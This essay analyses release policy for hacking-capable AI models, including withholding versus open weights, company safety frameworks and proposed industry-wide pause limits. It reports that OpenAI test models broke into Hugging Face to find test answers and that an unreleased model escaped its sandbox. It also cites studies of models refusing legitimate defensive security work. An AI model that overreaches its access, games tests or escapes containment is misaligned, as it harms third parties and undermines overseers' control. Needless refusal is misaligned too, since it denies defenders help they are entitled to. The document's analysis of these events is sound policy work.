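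Z.ai's behaviour is the best evidence that a rival copied the restraint. In June it released GLM-5.2 with no published safety framework. Two months later it held back GLM-5.3's weights and limited the model's most sensitive security functions to selected partners and verified users, under what KrASIA reported was a "trusted access" programme, a name that recalls OpenAI's. Z.ai had not accepted such limits for the previous model, and that change is stronger evidence than a similar policy alone would be. However, GLM-5.3 was also much better at building attacks, so Z.ai had more reason to be careful whatever the Americans did.

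Z.ai's period of restricted access was also very short, at about two weeks. That is long enough to test a model and warn a few companies, but far too short to repair the software that everyone else depends on. If a serious flaw takes about two weeks to fix on average, partners who found one on the first day would have finished the repair around the time the weights came out, leaving no time to get the update to users.

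Anthropic loosened its limits early. According to eWeek, it was still saying in May that safeguards had not kept pace with what the models could do, yet by mid-June it had released Fable 5. GLM-5.3 cannot have been the reason, because Z.ai did not announce it until August. GPT-5.5 may have been, since it was comparable and OpenAI was already selling it to the same customers. But Fable 5's safeguards were strict enough to block some legitimate security work, which suggests that Anthropic had not simply given up its caution to compete. Opening its tiers to more security professionals in October was a smaller concession, because by then anyone Anthropic turned away could download GLM-5.3.

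## What a delay is worth when others can find substitutes

Withholding an AI model helps only if it delays attackers longer than defenders, or if the defenders who have early access use the time well. Two studies from 2026 model this mathematically. Daniel Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* compares four release policies when everyone can look for a substitute. *The Oracle's Gambit*, by Landolt and colleagues, calculates how long a head start defenders should get when attackers can't find a substitute.

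### Who finds a substitute first

Commey divides the people affected into three groups. Skilled attackers, such as a state agency or an organised criminal gang, can steal weights, buy access through intermediaries or use a comparable foreign model. Casual misusers will use a dangerous model if it is free and easy to get, but won't go to much trouble for it. Defenders are scattered maintainers, companies and public bodies, many of them short of money and staff.

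Skilled attackers and defenders each find a substitute at a random time. A single number, the rate λ, describes how fast they tend to do it. The average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance of having a substitute by time t is

1 − e^(−λt)

Commey's model assumes that someone who has searched for a year is no closer to success than someone who started today. Its starting values are illustrative rather than measured: a success rate of 0.95 per year for skilled attackers, which gives an average wait of about 1.05 years, and 0.70 per year for defenders, which gives about 1.43 years.

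Suppose the company restricts its model for a year. Publishing it on the first day would have given everyone access, so the people who would have gained are those who still have no substitute at the end of the year.

| | Chance of having a substitute after a year | Extra chance of access if the company publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled attackers | 61% | 39 points |
| Defenders | 50% | 50 points |
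| Casual misusers | Close to 0 | Close to 100 points |

At these rates, withholding keeps the capability from more defenders than skilled attackers. It also stops nearly all casual misuse, because casual misusers hardly look for alternatives. A company that withholds a model may therefore achieve a lot against teenagers and petty criminals but little against foreign intelligence services.

The comparison between attackers and defenders reverses if defenders find substitutes faster. If the rate of finding substitutes is 0.2 for attackers and 1.5 for defenders, publication adds about 3.7 times as much for attackers as for defenders. The comparison can also reverse when attackers find substitutes faster, if the AI model is much more useful for attack than for defence.

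It isn't clear whether defenders or attackers found substitutes for Claude Mythos Preview first. Defenders who could prove their identity to OpenAI probably found one faster than most attackers. A volunteer maintainer without credentials, or a foreign hospital during the June export controls, may well have been slower.

### When attackers will get it anyway

"Attackers will get it anyway" is a good argument against withholding a model only under some conditions. Suppose skilled attackers already have the capability. Publishing the model would still increase casual misuse, and the company could never recall it. Publishing would also help defenders and give everyone other benefits, such as privacy and lower prices. If the drawbacks outweigh the benefits even in this case, restricting the model is the better policy no matter how quickly attackers find substitutes.

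If the benefits are greater, there may be a rate of substitution above which publication is better. In a simplified version of the model, where harm rises in proportion to attackers' capability, Commey derives this threshold:

λ* = ρ × θ / (1 − θ)

Here ρ is the yearly rate at which the model discounts the future, and θ is the net loss from publishing if attackers would otherwise never have found a substitute, divided by the harm attackers would do with the capability from the first day. With Commey's ρ of 0.35 and a θ of, say, 0.75, the threshold is 1.05. Restriction is then better unless attackers need less than about 11 months on average to find a substitute.

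### The chance that defenders finish in time

A company can also give chosen defenders the model first and publish it later. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argued in October that the world was in "a defender's window", a limited time to strengthen protections before advanced hacking capabilities became widely available. By then GLM-5.3's weights had been public for almost two months, so for many purposes the window had closed.

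Having early access doesn't protect anyone until they have fixed something. Commey therefore counts a window as successful only if defenders have their protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the company publishes. The chance of this depends on three quantities:

- μ, the rate at which chosen defenders put protection in place, so that they take 1/μ years on average
- λ, the rate at which skilled attackers find a substitute
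- τ, the length of the window in years

The chance that defenders finish in a tiny interval dt around time t is μe^(−μt) dt. The chance that attackers still have no substitute at that moment is e^(−λt). Multiplying these and adding up the results over the whole window gives

∫₀^τ μe^(−(μ+λ)t) dt = μ/(μ+λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ))

The part in brackets is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window ends, and the fraction in front is the chance that the defenders finish first.

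Take a window of one year. If μ is 2.5 and λ is 0.95, defenders need about five months on average and attackers about a year:

2.5/3.45 × (1 − e^(−3.45)) ≈ 0.725 × 0.968 ≈ 70%

If μ is 0.5 and λ is 4, defenders need two years on average and attackers three months:

0.5/4.5 × (1 − e^(−4.5)) ≈ 0.111 × 0.989 ≈ 11%

The same formula shows what a longer or shorter window would do.

| Length of window | Fast defenders, slow attackers (μ = 2.5, λ = 0.95) | Slow defenders, fast attackers (μ = 0.5, λ = 4) |
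|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 9% | 2% |
| Three months | 42% | 8% |
| Six months | 60% | 10% |
| One year | 70% | 11% |
| No limit | 72% | 11% |

Slow defenders gain almost nothing from a longer delay, because attackers will usually have found a substitute long before the defenders finish. An announcement of "a year's head start" is therefore little evidence of safety unless the company also knows how fast its partners can work.

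Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks, and even 9% is probably too high for so short a period. Under the formula, defenders are as likely to finish on the first day as on any later day they are still working, but a real patch takes time to write and test. The formula also describes only a typical recipient of early access, and everyone else has to wait until a recipient's fix reaches them.

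### If no substitute exists for a fixed time

The formula treats attackers and defenders as searching for substitutes separately, so it leaves out events that give both groups one at the same time. The publication of GLM-5.3 was such an event, since anyone with the hardware could download the model on the same day. For such events, it can make more sense to assume that no substitute exists for a fixed period and that everyone can then get one.

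Suppose the period is 5.5 months, the midpoint of the four to seven months by which AISI found open models trailing closed ones on hacking tasks. If the company plans a longer window than that, the arrival of the substitute ends the head start, and the chance that defenders finish in time is

1 − e^(−2.5 × 5.5/12) ≈ 68%

The figure is only about 20% when defenders are slow, with a μ of 0.5. Because the formula multiplies μ by the length of the delay, doubling defenders' speed helps exactly as much as doubling the delay. Either change would raise 68% to about 90%. A company can do little to slow its rivals, but it can pay for more people to repair software.

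These figures are worked examples, not estimates of how well Project Glasswing did. A benchmark lag is the time between the releases of two AI models with similar scores, whereas λ depends on when a particular attacker can use something good enough for the job. That may happen earlier than the benchmark lag implies if the attacker has a private model or can get past the safeguards on a hosted one. It may happen later if the attacker lacks the hardware, since Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for running Kimi K3.

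Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long skilled attackers take to get an adequate substitute and how long defenders take to turn access into working protection.

### Which release policy wins

Commey's full calculation adds the harms and benefits that the window formula leaves out, including casual misuse, the value of wide access, and the lasting loss from being unable to recall published weights. It then compares four policies across 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, spread evenly over ranges Commey chose. A second set of 2,048 combinations uses wider ranges.

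| Policy | Best in this share of the main combinations | Best in this share with wider ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Early access for chosen defenders, then open weights with safeguards | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access only | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | 6.8% | 10.6% |

The table's percentages count combinations, and nobody knows how likely each combination is in the real world, so the 43.6% for open weights with safeguards is not the probability that it is the best policy. The percentages also depend on the ranges chosen. Controlled access came first in 7.7% of combinations with narrower ranges and 32.3% with the widest. Of the 642 combinations in which early access came first, 118 were nearly ties.

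How the results change with each input is more informative than the totals. Controlled access won 2.5% of the combinations in the lowest quarter of the range for casual misuse and 38.2% in the highest. Its share fell from 25.3% in the quarter where skilled attackers found substitutes most slowly to 12.9% in the quarter where they found them fastest. The amount of casual misuse therefore mattered more in these tests than the speed of skilled attackers, which gets most of the attention in arguments about withholding.

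The share of wins going to controlled access also fell, from 31.5% to 6.5%, as the benefits of wide access rose from the bottom quarter of their range to the top. The model assumes that open release always provides at least as much of these benefits as controlled access, and Commey considers this its most consequential assumption. Readers who doubt that open weights bring large benefits have reason to give the 43.6% even less weight.

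With Commey's starting values, the best policy was to give chosen defenders 1.72 years of early access. It did only slightly better than publishing at once with safeguards. Commey warns against treating 1.72 years as advice, because it is close to the two-year maximum the calculation allowed.

The ranking also concerns what is best for society, which may not be what is best for the company. A developer may restrict a model too much because it earns subscription revenue from the restricted model whether or not the restriction slows any attacker. Another may publish too readily because openness wins it customers, while the misuse harms other people.

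### A game in which early access beats publication

Landolt and colleagues make a stronger case for giving defenders a head start. In their game, the company moves first and can publish a new AI model at once, withhold it from everyone, or give it to the defender some weeks before the attacker. The defender and the attacker then compete over one to three software flaws for up to 48 weekly rounds.

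Each side attempts one step a week. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and users then take nine weeks to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and build a working exploit. After that it can attack every week, though each attack does less damage as more users install the patch. The attacker can also work out the flaw from a published patch and then build an exploit.

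Landolt and colleagues solve the game backwards from the last week, finding each side's best move given what would follow. They then choose the release policy that maximizes the defender's welfare minus the company's cost of delay.

The nine weeks come from industry data, in which the average time to fix a flaw was about 63 days. The other speeds come from a panel of five AI "experts", all of them OpenAI's GPT-5.1 playing different roles, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer. The panel used benchmark results to estimate each step's chance of success in a given week. It put the chance of building an exploit at 14% with Claude Opus 4.6 and 26% with Mythos Preview. Its estimates for writing a patch were 24% and 31%.

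A step with a chance p of finishing each week takes 1/p weeks on average. If the attacker builds its own exploit and the defender needs one week to ship a finished patch, the panel's estimates imply the following times for a single flaw.

| Who has Mythos Preview | Attacker has a working exploit | Defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody; both use Opus 4.6 | After about 12 weeks | After about 13 weeks |
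| Both | After about 7 weeks | After about 10 weeks |
| Only the defender | After about 12 weeks | After about 10 weeks |

Giving both sides the better model speeds up both but widens the attacker's lead from about one week to three. Giving it only to the defender puts the defender ahead. Landolt and colleagues found the same pattern in the full game. When both sides moved from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34, and the defender was hardly better off.

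For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, with two flaws, the best period of early access was 24 weeks. Compared with immediate publication, it cut the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27, or by about a fifth. When Landolt and colleagues varied the panel's estimates at random, some early access was better than none in 80 to 95% of trials, depending on the pair of models.

The finding that a head start helps is firmer than the estimate of how long it should last. With one flaw instead of two, the best window was 12 weeks. The best length also depends on how much delay costs the company. Landolt and colleagues had no public data on this, so they picked a value from the range where the company faces a real trade-off. All five panel members were the same AI model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent people.

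The most important assumption here is that attackers stay a generation behind until the company chooses to release its model. No rival in the game can publish a comparable one, and Landolt and colleagues leave competition between companies to future work. In reality, GLM-5.3 arrived after about 143 days, so if it was good enough for attackers, Anthropic could not have given defenders 168 days of exclusive access. Once a good substitute exists, withholding the model longer costs the company money without keeping attackers behind.

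Commey's window formula gives a rough estimate of how much this assumption matters. With a μ of 2.5 and a window of 168 days, defenders have a 68% chance of finishing in time if no substitute appears. That chance falls to 58% if λ is 0.95 and to 37% if λ is 4. Early access can still be worthwhile at these lower chances, but the company has less reason to make the window long.

The game also has only one defender, who always gets early access. This makes early access look better than it is, because a real programme leaves out small security teams. The game has no casual misusers either, such as teenagers who start hacking once the model is public, so publication also looks better than it is.

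Later tests cast doubt on how easily defenders turn AI help into protection. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026), which Landolt co-wrote, tested AI models in five private software environments, so the models could not have seen the answers in training. The models scored higher at repair than at attack in two environments and lower in three. The GPT-5.1 panel, by contrast, had rated writing a patch as more likely to succeed than building an exploit.

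Heldt and colleagues also found that in 92 of the 524 test intervals after a defender had stopped the original exploit, another one worked. The intervals were not independent, so this is a rough guide to how often repairs fail. But both mathematical models assume that a finished defence works. If one repair in six failed, the 70% chance calculated earlier would fall to about 58%.

### What removable safeguards are worth

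Commey finds that safeguards on open weights can be worth having, even assuming that skilled attackers always remove them, because many casual misusers will give up when a model refuses. The safeguards are worthwhile if they prevent more harm from misuse than they cause by obstructing legitimate work.

At Commey's starting values, safeguards deter 62% of casual misuse that would otherwise cost 0.62 units of welfare a year. They also take away 13% of defensive work worth 1.50 units, if each unit of defensive capability prevents one unit of harm, and 0.06 units of other benefits. The yearly gain is then

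0.62 × 0.62 − 0.13 × 1.50 − 0.06 ≈ 0.13

The result turns negative if safeguards deter less than about 41% of casual misuse, unless they also reduce the lasting harm from publication. Developers therefore can't assume that safeguards deter people. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government testers found that Kimi K3 helped to develop exploits and carry out attacks without refusing. GLM-5.2 had also refused none of SaferAI's hacking tasks. For hacking, these two releases were much closer to open weights with minimal restrictions, which won least often, than to open weights with safeguards, which won most often.

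The obstruction of legitimate work is easier to measure. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 requests that students made to AI models while defending live systems in an American university competition. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them, close to Commey's 13%. The refusal rate varied by task. The models refused 43.8% of requests for help with securing systems, 34.3% of those about analysing malware and none of those about reading logs.

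The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the work was authorised, compared with 11.6% of the rest. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models treated these statements as a trick, since attackers often claim to be security researchers.

The study counts vague answers as refusals, and its three models date from 2024, so the figures may not describe current systems. But the problem persists. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards on its generally available models "block most cyber work", and offers vetted professionals versions that block less. Vetting lets a company keep strict safeguards for unvetted users without restricting every defender to the same degree, if defenders enrol before they need help.

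### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, Hugging Face discovered that an AI agent had broken into part of its systems and taken credentials and some internal data. Its security team had a record of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions and wanted AI models to help reconstruct the attack. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team first tried unnamed leading commercial models, which blocked the requests because the records were full of real attack commands and malicious code.

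The team switched to GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own computers, so none of the stolen credentials in the records left the company. The analysis took hours instead of the days the team thought it would usually take.

People quickly used the case to argue against safeguards. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said, "The guardrails actually impaired defensive security" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said that open models let defenders work "without asking anyone's permission". Delangue's business depends on open models, but the complaint was specific and believable, and it fits what Campbell and colleagues had measured.

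The day after Forlini's article, OpenAI (2026) revealed that the attackers were its own models. It had been testing the models' hacking skills with many of their usual safeguards switched off, and the models had broken into Hugging Face to look for the test answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published in August, attributed most of the intrusion to a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release.

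The case shows a limit of cautious release, since keeping the research model from the public did nothing to protect Hugging Face from OpenAI's own tests. Safeguards might have helped, because OpenAI found in later experiments that using ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the same test. The case doesn't show that offering a model to the public, with or without its weights, caused the break-in, or that publishing more weights would have prevented it.

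The case is also weak evidence that safeguards do more harm than good overall. Nobody has published how many requests the commercial models refused, how long the refusals delayed the response, or how well another model would have done in GLM-5.2's place. The attacks that safeguards prevent don't produce incident reports, so a single report about a blocked defender can't show whether the harm outweighs the benefit. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

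The safeguards didn't have to get in the way, either. OpenAI had been running its programme for vetted defenders since February, but it added Hugging Face only after the attack. Hugging Face advises other companies to have a capable model tested and ready to run on their own machines before an incident. Commey suggests instead that the AI company approve emergency responders in advance, relax the safeguards for a specific incident and keep records to review afterwards. That would be more useful to a small hospital, which is unlikely to have the computers or staff to run GLM-5.2.

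## Company safety frameworks: how they spread and when they loosen

A safety framework is a standing policy in which a developer names dangerous capabilities in advance and describes the safeguards it will need once its models have them. Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview, by contrast, applied to one model. Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Later that month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks too. Of all the cases, this one looks the most like one company's caution raising standards across an industry, but the leading companies have since weakened some of their promises, partly because of what rivals might do.

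### From one company to sixteen

Anthropic built its policy on "if-then" commitments. If a model became able to help make biological weapons, for example, the company would have to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. GovAI, an AI governance research group, writes in its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not have those safeguards ready in time. Anthropic described the safeguards for the next one or two generations of models in detail but left later ones largely undefined.

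Anthropic wanted rivals to copy its safety framework. Anthropic (2026) calls this hope a "race to the top" and reports that it partly came true, with OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopting "broadly similar frameworks" within a few months. Google DeepMind actually took eight months. Some companies also built filters for biological weapons questions like those Anthropic had developed to meet its own policy.

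Rivals copied the structure of these frameworks more closely than the obligation to stop. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades published by a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, criticizes OpenAI for letting its leaders override its Safety Advisory Group. The index also finds it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. At xAI, no procedure connects a crossed threshold to a decision about release, so the thresholds have almost no practical effect.

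On 21 May 2024 the UK government announced that the companies signing the Seoul commitments, from the United States, China, the Middle East and elsewhere, had promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), also required each company to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. But each company would set its own thresholds for intolerable risk, so it could avoid having to stop by setting a high threshold or none. The commitments also created no inspector and no penalty.

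### Imitation or pressure from governments

The order of publication fits Anthropic's account, but it also fits a simpler one in which governments were pressing all these companies at once. The law firm Freshfields notes that several had already signed voluntary principles that the White House promoted in 2023. The Seoul commitments built on agreements from Britain's AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Meta published its first framework in February 2025, the month of the Seoul deadline, which suggests the deadline influenced the company more than Anthropic's example from 17 months earlier.

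Later updates show the same influence. The Future of Life Institute observed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached.

Anthropic probably shaped the form of the frameworks, since tying safeguards to thresholds is a specific design and its version came first. Government influence better explains why so many companies adopted the design, and when. The two influences also reinforced each other. Governments could more easily ask for frameworks once Anthropic had shown that a company could write one and keep selling models, and GovAI considers the frameworks a foundation for later rules in California, New York and the EU.

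### Who followed through

Seven reviewers graded nine companies for the July 2026 index, using evidence up to 3 June. They judged the frameworks on four criteria: how well a company identifies risks, how it analyses and evaluates them, what it does to reduce them, and who inside or outside the company oversees the process. Each reviewer chose how much weight to give each criterion, and the Future of Life Institute averaged the results. The earlier grades come from the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

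| Company | Signed at Seoul | Framework grade, December 2025 | Framework grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C+ | C |
| Meta | Yes | D+ | C- |
| xAI | Yes | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | Yes | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | No | F | F |
| Mistral | Yes | Not graded | F |

Anthropic's grade rose in the period when it dropped its unconditional promise to pause, although the same reviewers strongly criticised that change. The criteria reward detail and provisions for outside review, and the new policy had more of both. A good grade therefore doesn't show that a company would hold back a model when doing so was expensive.

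Z.ai did sign at Seoul, under its earlier name, Zhipu. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, notes that it was the only Chinese company to do so. Zhipu was also among the first to sign a similar set of Chinese promises, according to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)*.

Z.ai has not kept the promise it made in Seoul. In December 2025, the index reported that the company was developing a plan for existential risks. In July 2026, about 16 months after the deadline, the reviewers found that Z.ai still had not published a framework and largely deferred to government guidance, which they called "complete passivity". By then, Z.ai had published the weights of GLM-5.2, which CAISI judged was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. Because Z.ai had announced no thresholds, nobody outside the company could say whether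 GLM-5.2 exceeded any.

The reviewers found Z.ai more transparent than its Chinese peers, and it answered the index's survey, which Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not. It also co-wrote Tse, Galeev and colleagues' 2026 risk framework for open-weight models. After the index stopped collecting evidence, Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights, which is closer to what it promised at Seoul than anything it did for GLM-5.2. But a general framework written with others doesn't specify what would make Z.ai withhold its next model.

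Mistral, a French company under much closer European regulation, also signed at Seoul and received a lower grade than Z.ai, so Z.ai's nationality is a poor explanation for its failure. Both companies compete by giving models away. Such a company sacrifices more by promising to stop, because it can't release a dangerous model under close monitoring as OpenAI can.

### Promises that depend on rivals

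In April 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* added a provision allowing the company to adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

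Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this provision, along with OpenAI's decision to stop requiring tests for political disinformation. The conditions make the provision less permissive than the headline version, since OpenAI can't use it quietly or just because it expects a rival to be careless. But OpenAI decides whether the conditions are met, and "meaningfully" is open to interpretation. A company can remove most of its own safeguards and still be more protective than a reckless rival.

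Anthropic had also been loosening its policy, at first for reasons unrelated to competition. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that in October 2024 the company began doing full assessments every six months instead of every three, because the shorter interval had crowded out better testing. In May 2025 it stopped requiring its stricter security standard to withstand sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main biological danger was many people getting past a model's safeguards, more than an employee stealing the weights. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic made the change in the same month it first put the stricter safeguards into effect, so outsiders couldn't easily tell whether it was fixing a flaw in the standard or making the standard easier to meet.

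The rewrite of 24 February 2026 was a much larger change. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. An appendix describes when rivals' behaviour would oblige Anthropic to act.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
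| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that case | Match or exceed their safety, and delay until it does |
| A competitor uses a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

These commitments don't cover what may be the most likely situation, a close race in which at least one rival is careless. Nothing in the appendix would then require Anthropic to delay, although the company says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too. The promise to match a rival's better safeguard is more encouraging because it commits Anthropic to copying good practice, which most companies do only when it suits them.

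The current version also defines a "highly capable" model narrowly, as one that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or one that plausibly helped double the pace of AI progress. The delay commitments therefore didn't require Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview for its hacking skill. Anthropic restricted the model anyway, six weeks after the rewrite. In that case it was more careful than it had promised to be, but customers and rivals can't count on a company doing that.

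Anthropic gave several reasons for the rewrite. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but slower laboratory studies didn't clearly show that the risk was high. The federal government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. And one company might be unable to achieve some safeguards alone, such as security against the most capable governments, which the research organisation RAND judged "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have defined the later safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but thought that would go against the policy's purpose.

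Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, treats Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy as a question of trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he objects that the company abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the changes at Anthropic, replies that such specific commitments were a mistake and that ambitious public goals work better.

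The trouble with the biology tests shows that Karnofsky has a point about specific thresholds. But an unreliable test is a reason to replace it, or to stop when the result is unclear, not a reason to make the decision to pause depend on competitors. That part of the rewrite needs the separate argument that pausing alone would do harm.

By July 2026 the index's reviewers had found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause as well. The panel called this "moving the goalposts" (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). The evidence that the loosening spread by imitation is no better than the evidence that the frameworks did. All four companies faced stronger competition and a less demanding American government, and either could have led each of them to retreat without an example to follow.

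### The argument against restraint by one company

Anthropic's policy contains a careful version of the argument. Catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do. If one pauses to improve its safeguards, the others continue, and those with the weakest protections determine how fast the field moves. The company that paused can no longer do safety research on the best models or use its position for the public good, so pausing alone could leave the world less safe than continuing.

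The claim that risk depends on every developer is truer of some dangers than others. If one company carelessly releases a model that can hack, attackers everywhere can use it, whatever other companies do. But the break-in at Hugging Face came from OpenAI's internal tests, so OpenAI could have prevented it by stopping them, even if every rival had continued testing.

Rivals also probably wouldn't continue at the same speed if the leader stopped. A leader's work helps followers move faster, as GPT-3 probably did for Google and DeepMind. Followers would lose some of that help, but the strongest could still make progress with their own researchers and computing power.

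A company has to pause for a fairly long time to lose its lead. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training efforts in August, after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox (a sealed test environment), and moved resources to safety. The company stopped training and testing its most capable models again in September, for 11 days according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI says the September pause had "a real competitive cost", which is plausible, but the company was still among the leaders in December. The best open-weight models have usually been months behind, so a pause of a few weeks is unlikely to let one of them take the lead.

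Arguments against halting development are much weaker as arguments against delaying a release, because a company can withhold a finished model and keep training the next one. Anthropic did so with Mythos Preview. It gave up some sales, and perhaps some of the money for future research, but it didn't stop work and let others overtake it.

If Anthropic stopped, the most likely new leader would be OpenAI or Google DeepMind, whose frameworks scored C+ and C in the index, against Anthropic's B-. Losing the lead to either would be a smaller loss than losing it to a company with no framework. But every leading company can tell itself that it is the careful one, and if they all reason this way, they will all continue and use each other as an excuse.

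Finally, the argument assumes that a careful company does more good in front than behind. Anthropic's influence on other companies' frameworks is evidence for this, as is the head start it gave software maintainers. But a lead has safety value only if the company is willing to give up some of it to be careful, rather than always keep going to protect it.

The argument is therefore strongest against a long halt in training when a reckless rival is close behind. It is a much weaker reason to abandon short pauses, vetted access or outside testing.

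### Whether the companies want the same thing

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Their statement did not call for an immediate pause. According to The Decoder, the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

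Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a standard problem in game theory. Suppose company A values the possible outcomes as follows, with higher numbers better:

| | Company B pauses | Company B continues |
|---|---|---|
| Company A pauses | 3 | 0 |
| Company A continues | 4 | 1 |

Company A does better by continuing, whether B pauses or continues. If B has the same preferences, both continue and get 1 each, although both would prefer to pause and get 3 each. Promises to pause don't help, because each company gains by breaking its promise.

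But these numbers are right only if A would rather win the race than have both companies pause. If A's leaders mean what they say about the dangers, the 4 for winning should be lower. If it is 2, A prefers to pause when B does. If B pauses with probability p, A expects 3p from pausing and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, from continuing, so pausing is better when p is above one half.

In this second game, good evidence about rivals can change what a company does, and conditional promises like Anthropic's make sense. They are still fragile when there are many rivals. If a company needs all four of its competitors to pause, and each independently has an 80% chance of pausing, the chance that all four will is only 41%.

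The companies' statements don't show whether they would slow down if their rivals did too. The Future of Life Institute complained in July that every company's call for a pause depended on rivals in several countries stopping at the same time under verifiable terms, and that none had promised to go first. It added that the companies had not defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would judge. By September, AI executives and researchers were urging governments and rivals to impose restraint on everyone, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Companies that really wanted to slow down together would do this, but companies that didn't would also risk little by asking when nobody is likely to agree.

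### Limits agreed between companies

In November 2026 Pachocki proposed a more definite plan. According to Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), companies would adopt common limits on their models and promise not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that the limits on how far AI may exceed people could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

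Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later training that makes it a useful assistant. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the word, or piece of a word, that actually comes next at position i, then over N positions

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

perplexity = e^loss

A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations. Lower perplexity is better, so a limit would be a floor that no company's model could go below unless the company showed adequate safeguards.

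A limit on perplexity has an advantage over a limit on computing power, because companies keep getting more from the same chips. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who made this point but doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. He welcomed the proposal, offered to collaborate on shared measures and published Anthropic's loss figures, but thought loss had drawbacks as the basis for a limit. He also stressed that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code.

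Z.ai says all of GLM-5.3's gains came from further training of an existing base model, so a limit on the base model's perplexity would probably not have registered any change.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress such a limit would not prevent. Among open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity, scores on Epoch AI's general index rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a plausible range of 35 to 75%. If that held for the leading companies, a limit would at best roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts the figure would carry over exactly, and companies that could no longer improve their base models would probably put more effort into everything else.

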